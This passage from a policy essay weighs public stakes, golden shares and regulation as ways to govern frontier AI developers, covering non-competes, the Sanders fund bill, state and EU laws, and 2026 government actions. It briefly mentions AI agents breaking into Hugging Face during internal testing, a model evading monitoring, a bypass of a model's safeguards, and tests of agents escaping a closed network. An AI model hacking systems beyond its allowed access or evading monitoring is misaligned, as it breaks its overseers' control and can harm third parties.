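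Stricter enforcement also seems to slow innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that when states made non-competes easier to enforce, firms invested more in research but produced fewer patents, with some evidence that knowledge spread less. An earlier version, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, estimated that an average-sized change in the law reduced patents, weighted by how often they were cited, by 16–19%. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) estimated a 13% fall in patents and a 22% fall in inventor mobility. ProMarket reported that the losses were especially large in young, fast-growing sectors.

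Slower innovation might appeal to a public owner worried about the speed of AI development, but it would affect safety research too. These estimates also come from laws that applied to every employer in a state, whereas a public owner could impose non-competes only on its own firm. Researchers could avoid the restriction by joining a rival from the start.

### What the law allows

California law largely prevents OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters there, from using noncompete agreements to stop researchers from joining competitors. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Marx and Fleming quote, voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024 the state has also prohibited employers from trying to enforce such agreements,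 even if the employee signed them elsewhere.

The United States has no general federal ban on non-compete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted one in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025, though it can still challenge particular agreements. Most states allow non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope.

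In the UK, where DeepMind has its headquarters, courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In November 2025 the government began consulting on whether to limit or ban non-competes.

### Ways to keep researchers, and what they cost

Where non-competes are legal, they burden staff much more than the firm. The University of Michigan's *Locked in* reports lower wages among high-tech workers in states that enforce non-competes. Balan (2021), an FTC employee writing in a personal capacity, adds that they make it harder to leave an abusive employer. In AI, they could also stop a researcher who thinks their laboratory is reckless from moving somewhere safer.

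Paid leave between jobs is fairer. British employers often use "garden leave", in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll but does no work. If 50 researchers each earning $1 million a year took twelve months' leave, it would cost $50 million, less than 1% of the $6 billion training run in the earlier example. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by less than a year, so much of what a leaver knew about specific methods would be out of date by the end of the leave, though general skill would last longer. In California the firm could offer such leave but not require it, so a researcher could refuse it and join a rival immediately.

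A public owner could also pay departing researchers to spend their non-compete periods testing models at a government institute. One founder whom Marx interviewed spent the year of his non-compete as an unpaid visiting researcher at a university.

Secrecy duties are legal in all these places. They let people change jobs but forbid them to pass on confidential methods. These duties are hard to enforce because researchers cannot forget which experiments failed and because, as Marx and Fleming point out, a company can easily discover where a former employee works but not what that person tells new colleagues.

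Strict secrecy can also suppress warnings. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, which the company denied. StartupCafe reports that one alleged breach involved giving information to an outside group that evaluates AI. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed. A public owner could reduce such disputes by having its firm write down which dangers staff may report, and to which evaluators and regulators. Some cases would remain difficult, because explaining how a model evaded monitoring might also reveal how the firm trained it.

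Better pay avoids these legal problems, but rivals can raise their offers too. It may work best alongside benefits that researchers can't get elsewhere, such as computing time for long-term research and freedom to publish safety results.

The owner should not try to keep every researcher. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose safety framework other companies imitated. A safety researcher who joins a careless rival can bring tests and habits that its managers would not have developed themselves, and may be more persuasive as a colleague than as an outside critic. The publicly owned firm could also lend safety staff to its competitors for a few months, although those competitors might respond by speeding up development, as in Gan's model.

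## Compelled stakes and golden shares for every domestic developer

Researchers, customers and investors can escape a publicly owned firm's caution by moving to a domestic rival, but only if the rival does not have the same owner. A law that gave the public a stake in every large domestic developer would remove most of those alternatives at once. Senator Sanders introduced a bill intended to do this, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026. The bill is far from becoming law. It is with the Senate Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity*, and The Center Square found no cosponsors the day after its introduction. But its clauses show what an industry-wide rule has to settle and how developers might avoid it.

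### Which companies would owe shares

The U.S. Senate bill applies to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from an AI business. Developing, distributing or selling a model counts as an AI business if training the model took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Data centres, chips and advanced robotics also count, so Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* predicts that the bill will cover Tesla, Nvidia and Dell.

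The test uses receipts, not profits, so a developer that loses billions can still owe shares. A developer cannot avoid this by splitting into smaller companies, because the bill combines the receipts of companies under common control.

The computing threshold applies to the model, whoever trained it, so a company that sells access to someone else's open-weight model would count as a distributor. The Treasury would adjust the threshold each year to account for more efficient training methods. If developers needed half as much computing for the same result, the threshold would halve to 5 × 10²⁴. Without this adjustment, a follower that relied on distillation could build a model as capable as those above the threshold while staying below it.

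A covered company would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50% of every class, regardless of its charter. It would also have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses. The public would then own half of the business that builds Google's Gemini models, but none of the search engine. Google could no longer own the Gemini business, which would lose its easiest source of money.

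The penalty for handing over too few shares is based on a rate of 60%. The penalty would give the Treasury a majority of every class of shares, which is more control than it gets from a company that hands over all the shares it owes.

### Developers at the edge of the bill

The bill covers "any corporation or partnership" that meets the tests, without mentioning nationality. What the Treasury could actually collect is narrower.

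| Developer | Under the literal wording | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with frontier computing power but no revenue | Outside | Outside until it starts selling |
| Non-profit that publishes open weights | Outside if it takes in $200 million or less | Outside, though American companies that sell access to its models may owe shares |
| Foreign laboratory selling in the US | Inside above $200 million | Treasury might get half of a US subsidiary |
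| American laboratory that moves its registration abroad | Inside | Inside, unless much of the business moves too |
| New laboratory that former US staff start abroad | Inside above $200 million | Outside, except for any US subsidiary |

A laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence could train a frontier model for years without owing a share. The bill treats research as a business, but money from investors is not revenue. Interest on that money could complicate this, because American tax rules often count interest as gross receipts, and a laboratory with $5 billion in the bank would earn $200 million a year at 4%. But the bill counts only receipts from the AI business, so a court might well leave the interest out. Congress could close this gap by covering any company that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever it earns.

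A non-profit that gives its models away would normally fail the receipts test as well. Even if it earned enough from grants or services to pass, the Treasury might get nothing, because the bill defines a corporation's equity as its stock and many non-profits have no stock.

It is less clear whether the tax would apply to foreign laboratories. Bernie Sanders seems to have had American companies in mind. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes the targets as the largest AI companies "in our country". The bill also has rules to stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad, which would be unnecessary if the tax already applied to every foreign company. American courts generally presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so a court would probably choose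 the narrower reading.

The wider reading would not help the Treasury much. France's Mistral AI issues its shares under French law, and the Treasury cannot vote shares that the company refuses to issue. The Treasury would at least know which foreign developers were selling to large American customers, because buyers of more than $25 million of AI products and services would have to report their purchases, according to a U.S. Senate summary of the bill. But the main penalties are a demand for more shares and a $1 million charge for failing to file a return, and neither would deter a large company that the Treasury cannot force to issue shares.

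An American subsidiary is easier to reach. If Mistral sold its models through one, the Treasury could demand half of that subsidiary. The public owner might then keep a dangerous model off the American market, but it would have no vote on how Mistral trained its next model in France.

### Moving abroad to avoid the stake

Suppose an American laboratory becomes the subsidiary of a new Swiss parent. If the laboratory's old shareholders own more than half of the parent, the bill treats the parent as American. If new investors own 60%, the parent still counts as American when its senior managers work mainly in the United States and the group has at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there.

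The laboratory can avoid both rules by doing substantial business in its new home country. Under the Treasury regulations that the bill adopts, that means having at least a quarter of each of its staff, pay, assets and income there, and income is counted where the customers are. Hardly any AI company could make a quarter of its sales in Switzerland, so the bill is quite strong against a company that moves its headquarters only on paper.

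The rules are much weaker against people who start again elsewhere, because they apply only when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American company's property. Ten researchers who resign and found a laboratory in London take knowledge but no property, so the rules do not affect them. London's Ineffable Intelligence shows that investors will fund such a laboratory. The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the tax could trigger offshoring, and new laboratories abroad seem a more likely form of it than a famous company reincorporating abroad.

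### What half of every class would control

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so the commission could put jobs or solvency ahead of a longer safety test.

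The commission would put as many representatives on each board as its shares allowed. At exactly 50%, that number depends on who else votes. The first two rows below assume that 80% of the ordinary private shares vote and that all of them oppose the Treasury.

| Company | Votes cast after the tax | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Many small shareholders | Treasury 50, others 40 | Treasury elects the whole board |
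| Founder who used to have 60% of the votes | Treasury 50, founder 30, others 16 | Treasury elects the whole board |
| A few private owners who vote together | Treasury 50, owners 50 | Tie, so the current directors stay |

The bill would end many founders' control because it halves their special votes as well. If a vote for directors is tied, Delaware law keeps the existing directors in office, though a court can appoint a custodian if the shareholders remain deadlocked.

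At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote. If the Treasury received a matching share and the two split that 50.1%, each would carry 25.05%. Half of the ordinary voting shares would add 24.95%, giving the Treasury exactly 50%. If some other shareholders did not vote, it could elect the three directors whom the founders now choose.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's special share lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The Treasury would also receive a matching share of that class, but if it and the trust disagreed, the trust's existing directors would stay in place. The public would own half of Anthropic and have three of the seven board seats.

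The Treasury might get no board seats at OpenAI. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If that right belongs to a special class of shares, the Treasury would receive half of the class and could block new appointments. If it belongs to the foundation by name, the Treasury's shares would not elect any directors, because the bill does not override rights of appointment. Either way, the bill would disrupt the present arrangement, because it prohibits an AI company from sharing directors with any organisation that is not an AI company, and many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards.

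Sanders's office expects the commission to use its votes to block harmful decisions. A holder of half the votes can block a merger or a change to the charter, since those need shareholders' approval, but a company can release a model without that approval. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The lawyer Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a decision.

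A commission with half of a board's seats would therefore need one more director's vote to pass a rule that no model may be released without the board's approval. Once the rule passed, the commission's directors could block any release on their own. Until then, a deadlocked board would leave managers free to keep releasing models.

The commission might also be reluctant to slow the companies down, because the fund's yearly payments would depend mainly on their dividends. The bill authorises payments of 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion on Sanders's estimate of a $7 trillion fund, and the fund cannot sell shares to make them. To provide the full amount, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive half.

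### Would a common safety standard break the voting ban?

Under the bill, the commission may not use its rights in competing companies to coordinate their "competitive conduct", or in any way that has that effect. This is meant to stop one shareholder from turning rivals into a cartel, an old worry about common owners. But a public owner of every domestic developer would want to coordinate them on safety.

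Some common standards look safe from challenge. If the commission's directors voted for strong protection against model theft at every company, they would hardly affect competition, since weak security does not win customers. Requiring the same tests for dangerous abilities would add costs but leave each company to choose its launch date.

A three-month delay at every company is harder to defend. Developers compete on speed, and the delay would postpone all their launches. Even if the commission cared only about safety, its votes would coordinate competitors. A common limit on the computing power used for training would probably be the clearest breach, because it would restrict what the companies can make.

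Supporters could argue that the commission has to promote public safety at every company, so Congress cannot have meant to prohibit common safety rules. That argument is persuasive for rules on tests and security but weaker for rules that set a common pace, because fair competition is also one of the commission's goals.

The ban causes the most trouble for conditional restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that a firm should slow down only while its rivals do the same. A commission that tied its votes at OpenAI to Anthropic's behaviour would, almost by definition, be coordinating the two. The ban could make restraint much less effective, since restraint at one laboratory achieves much less in Gan's model than a common rule.

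Nobody knows how strictly a court would apply the ban. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* questions how anyone could enforce it when every representative has the same goals. It also cites section 8 of the Clayton Act, which prevents one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The commission could presumably send a different person to each board, but they would all still work for the same owner.

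The bill sets no penalty for breaking the ban. It protects representatives against claims that they put public goals ahead of profits, but it does not clearly protect them against claims that they coordinated competitors. Cautious commissioners might avoid common rules for fear of a lawsuit. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts published safety standards, including limits on speed, as long as the commission never discusses prices or customers.

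### OpenAI's proposal of 5% from every laboratory

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a much smaller stake. In talks that the Financial Times reported in July 2026, he proposed giving 5% of the company to a public fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would have to agree to give similar stakes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal would need Congress's approval.

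At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. If OpenAI gave up that much while its rivals gave nothing, only its shareholders would bear the cost. Hindustan Times' opinion piece *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* suggested that the company wanted political favours in return, such as faster approvals or federal contracts. If every rival gave the same share, OpenAI would lose most of that advantage, so including them makes the proposal fairer.

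Requiring all five companies to agree also makes the proposal much more likely to fail. If each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. In reality, the companies' choices affect one another, and each company has a reason to wait for the rest.

Anthropic has not shown much interest in government ownership. In July a source told Reuters that the company had not discussed it with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic later pledged 5% of its shares to a benefit fund inside the company. Those shares would be worth about $100 billion at Anthropic's November valuation. The public might benefit from the money, but the government would get no votes.

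None of these reports mentions the government getting a veto, a board seat or a right to see test results. Without such terms, the 5% plan would provide no coverage even if every laboratory signed up. A voluntary deal could in principle include them, and a company that agreed to a veto could not easily call it a seizure.

The administration did not need shares to influence releases in 2026. According to Engadget, it had already ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models, and OpenAI had limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved.

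### Golden shares and the legal occasions for them

A golden share could give its holder direct power over model releases, which owning half of Anthropic's shares would not reliably control. For example, the holder might have 30 days to veto the release of a model that failed a specified test. Existing shareholders would keep their dividends and most of their votes. But a veto can only block actions, so the holder could not use it to make a company hire more security staff or run a better test.

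Governments have usually obtained special rights when a company needed something from them.

| Company | What it needed | What the state obtained |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | Permission for a Japanese buyer to take it over | Veto over plant closures and other decisions |
| Intel | Subsidies that the government had promised | Nearly 10% of the shares, with votes tied to the board's advice |
| ByteDance | Chinese licences for its apps | 1% of a subsidiary and a board seat |
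| OpenAI | No objection from California to its restructuring | Power for a safety committee to halt releases |

The government required the U.S. Steel share as a condition of letting the sale go ahead, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. It has since used the share to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois, the Hindustan Times reports. The share came out of a review of foreign ownership, but the government used it to save jobs. A future government could likewise use a veto over AI releases for reasons unrelated to its original purpose, perhaps to punish a laboratory whose model criticised the president.

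An American AI laboratory would face a similar review if a foreign company tried to buy it. Some smaller foreign investments also need approval, but a laboratory can avoid these reviews by raising money from American investors.

In China, a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and gained one of its three board seats. The regulator already had influence because the company's apps need its permission to operate. The United States has no general licence for AI developers that could give a regulator the same influence.

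Offering public support is a more promising way to obtain a stake. According to the American Action Forum, the administration has acquired stakes through the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, and by converting loans into shares. Kalash lists public computing power, defence contracts, energy support and access to chips as possible grounds for a stake in an AI developer. In each case, a laboratory that disliked the terms could refuse the help. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants but not for data centres, The Financial Express reported.

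California secured a safety check on OpenAI without taking any shares. OpenAI's for-profit business belonged to a charity, so the state's attorney general had a say when the company restructured in October 2025. Under the resulting agreement, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own standards, according to Stokel-Walker. This is probably the closest existing equivalent of a golden share over AI safety, although the state has no vote on the committee. Few other laboratories grew out of a charity, so California could not repeat the deal across the industry.

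European governments must also satisfy the European Union's Court of Justice, because golden shares can discourage investors from other member states. In 2002 the court ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which let ministers refuse large shareholdings without clear criteria. On the same day it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The Belgian government could object only to decisions about specified energy assets, had to act within a deadline and had to give reasons that a court could review. The court would be more likely to uphold a European veto over AI releases if the veto followed the Belgian model, with published tests, a short deadline and a right of appeal.

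The government has no existing occasion to demand a golden share from every American developer, so it would need an act of Congress. A law that made every developer accept a release veto would work much like a licence. Sanders has since turned to licensing. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligence and requiring federal authorisation for other advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

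### Objections to compelled stakes

Many opponents regard the 50% tax as a seizure of property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. If courts applied that rule here, compensation could cost around $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. The Congressional Research Service warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, as IANS (2026) reported.

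Supporters can reply that courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, and that the bill calls this one an excise on AI activity. But the amount depends on a company's shares, not on how much AI activity it carries out, so it looks like a property tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes on property among the states by population, which the bill does not do.

Sanders and his critics also disagree about who has a moral claim to the gains. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public deserves a share. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's argument supports some public claim on the profits, but it doesn't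 justify setting that claim at exactly half or limiting it to Americans, since people all over the world wrote the books and code used to build the models.

Magness also warned that companies that stayed in the United States would be at a disadvantage. The bill's rule for new shares supports this warning. Suppose a covered company worth $90 billion raises $10 billion from investors, who receive 10% of the enlarged company. The Treasury keeps its 50%, which rises in value from $45 billion to $50 billion. The existing private shareholders' stake falls from $45 billion to $40 billion, whereas shareholders of an uncovered company would lose nothing by raising the same amount on the same terms.

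The company could borrow instead, but debt is risky for a developer that may have to pause. Congress could remove most of this penalty by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at the market price. The Treasury would then be diluted like other investors. Its stake would shrink gradually, to 45% in this example, and it would be less able to block decisions, but the company would be better able to compete.

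The American Action Forum also expects favouritism to weaken competition inside the United States. A stake in every large domestic developer at least removes the government's reason to favour one of them over the others. The bill also prohibits the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. Neither measure helps foreign companies, or domestic ones below the threshold, if the government shuts them out to protect its investments.

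The threshold could distort competition. If an AI company were worth $4 billion and had receipts just under $200 million, its private owners would gain from crossing the threshold only if the company's value rose above $8 billion. A frontier laboratory that expects to be worth hundreds of billions would cross it anyway, but a smaller company might turn customers away to stay below it. A stake that rose in steps from 5% to 50% as receipts grew would give the smaller company less reason to do so.

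## What regulation reaches that ownership does not

A government can regulate companies it does not own, but a law binds only the firms that meet its scope test, and legislators have drawn those tests narrowly. Coverage at home is therefore less complete than supporters of regulation often suggest when they argue that a law binds every firm in a jurisdiction, whereas a shareholder can direct only the firms it has bought. A domestic rival outside the law's scope could still take over work that a careful firm gave up.

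### Which developers the laws cover

The main laws on frontier models are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws use the number of computing operations used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it could be.

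| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
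| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with full duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same computing and revenue tests | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
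| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million, with a computing test modelled on California's | Similar to New York's, plus summaries of risks from internal use and a yearly outside audit | Separate limit for repeat violations | January 2027, audits January 2028 |

The EU's AI Act has the longest reach. It applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is headquartered, and offering a model for download counts. An American public owner has no vote at Moonshot AI, but the EU can require Moonshot to test a powerful model that it offers to Europeans. Open-weight developers are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

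Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks on developers. It will make large developers hire independent auditors, whereas earlier laws relied largely on developers' own disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Large developers will also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

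### How developers fall outside them

Revenue thresholds miss laboratories that have not started selling. California requires less of frontier developers with under $500 million in revenue, and their shorter report is due only when they release a model. A laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence could therefore train a very capable model with few obligations under California law beyond reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

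Computing thresholds miss developers that can train equally capable models with less computing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the yearly improvement in the efficiency of AI methods at about 400%. Even a fourfold gain would let a developer match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations a year later using 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the California threshold but above the European one. After two years, the developer would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model below its threshold, but only if it is aware of the model.

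Ball notes that thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed some that were clearly at the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 is a likely example. DeepSeek built it on V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token.

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, and would cover the models they use only internally. Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. California and Illinois require regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but these do not give officials the power to stop the work. This gap matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and an unreleased model was involved, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook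 private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

A foreign laboratory with no staff or assets in Europe can ignore a European fine. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but the order would not delete copies people had already downloaded. An established company can legally avoid the European rules by not offering its best model in Europe, while continuing to train and sell it elsewhere.

American fines are also small. California's legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while debating the bill, according to its records. At its August 2026 sales rate of about $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. Its maximum European fine would be about $1.2 billion. A firm that expects to gain weeks on its rivals by skipping a required report might accept the American fine, although it would also have to weigh the bad publicity.

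### What an owner can do without a law

An owner's clearest advantage over a regulator is speed. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 27 May 2026, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* (2026), and the audit duty begins 19 months later. A public owner with a majority on the board could hire an auditor within days. The laboratory might release several generations of models before the Illinois duty begins.

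An owner can also stop a project that breaks no rule. Suppose a laboratory's staff use an unreleased model to write most of the code for its successor, and the monitoring team says it can no longer keep up. Under the California law, the company would describe the risk in its next summary. Its directors could halt the project the same day, without having to prove that it was illegal or had harmed anyone.

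Spending is the hardest of the three for a regulator to control. A law could require a quarter of all chips to go to safety research, but managers could relabel ordinary product work as safety. In Gan's model, they would also put all the remaining chips into capability research. Directors approve the budget, can see which teams use the chips, and could replace a manager who complied with the rule but ignored its purpose.

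A public owner's power extends only to the firms it controls. It also lacks the protections that make regulation slow, such as published reasons and a right of appeal. That is normal for a shareholder managing its own property, but it is less comfortable when the shareholder is a government and hundreds of millions of people use the product.

### The orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restrained two specific companies without owning shares in either. President Trump began with a voluntary approach. According to Fortune (2026), he ordered officials on 2 June to set up a review of new frontier models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the review.

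Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known.

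The order had the same coverage problem as a stake in one firm. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but if it was right, an attacker could switch to GPT-5.5, and the order did almost nothing to reduce the danger that had prompted it. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. That is a good objection to the standard, and it also suggests why officials might find it easier to act against one company than to write a rule for all.

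The legal basis was doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several difficulties:

- The regulation that the letter cited deals with military-intelligence users from certain countries, among them Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals.
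- Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees an answer and never the model's weights or code.
- Export rules do not apply to software that is already widely available.

The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. The essay's counterargument is that engineers can sometimes recover the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The software company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

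The third difficulty matters most for coverage. A developer that has published its weights could claim that exception more easily than Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret. Export law is therefore weakest for models with published weights, which nobody can recall. It also does not let the US government control a model that a Chinese company trains and releases in China.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again from late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models, according to a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but these commitments did not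 bind other developers.

After a government request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in late June and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. Neither that report nor CNA's mentions a formal order, so there may have been nothing for a court to review. Altman accepted the case for testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

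By early August the administration had a common procedure, which it did not publish. Nolan reports that developers may hand a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined those abilities or risks. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, which spares their developers a delay, but some of those developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

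These episodes weaken the claim that only an owner can act before a rule exists, because the Commerce Department stopped two models without waiting for Congress. A majority on Anthropic's board would have given the government a sounder legal basis for the same decision, and the government could have kept the models available to the company's safety researchers. It would still have had no more control over GPT-5.5.

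### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The single page commits each company to four things:

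1. controls that monitor a model during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

An owner with enough directors on the board could order all four at its own firm. The accord provides for them, on paper, at most of the leading American developers. That is far more coverage than any stake yet proposed by agreement with a single company would give.

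Nobody can enforce the US AI accord, though Trump called its commitments "morally binding". It has no penalties and no timetable, according to Stan (2026) in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. Stan adds that Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, so one of the companies under scrutiny largely set the terms.

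Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but did not sign the accord. No Chinese or European developer signed it, nor did new American laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence. The accord refers to everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, but companies that did not sign have made no commitments under it.

A voluntary commitment could still have some indirect effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A victim of an AI accident might therefore argue in court that a developer without an outside auditor had been negligent. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices.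 A signatory that ignored its public promise would be easier to pursue. But lawsuits and FTC enforcement would come only after something had gone wrong.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which creates a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If Congress wrote the standard, the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.

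The accord allows its commitments to be made law "over time". A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of them. Jay Clayton, head of the federal task force on the subject, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

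### Trying a standard at one firm before making it law

Ownership and regulation could work in sequence. The public owner would first have its own firm adopt a safety measure, such as a test of whether agents can escape from a closed network. The firm would publish what the test found, how long it took and what it cost. A legislature could then require every developer to run the test. The other developers would have a working version to copy, and would find it harder to claim that the rule was impossible to follow.

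The four-firm market used earlier shows how much the sequence could matter. Total risk is 80 a year if no firm adopts the safety measure, 72 if only one owned firm does, and 36 if all four do. The example leaves out foreign firms.

| What happens | Total risk over five years |
|---|---|
| No ownership and no law | 400 |
| One owned firm, no law | 360 |
| No ownership, law after three years | 312 |
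| One owned firm, law after three years | 288 |
| One owned firm, law after two years | 252 |
| One owned firm, law after four years | 324 |

If the law arrives after three years whether or not the government owns a firm, owning one lowers the total by 24. If the trial also brings the law forward by a year, the total falls by another 36. The trial is therefore more useful as evidence for legislators than as direct protection. In the last row, ministers feel that their stake has dealt with the problem and the law comes a year later as a result, which leaves the public worse off than if the government had never bought the shares.

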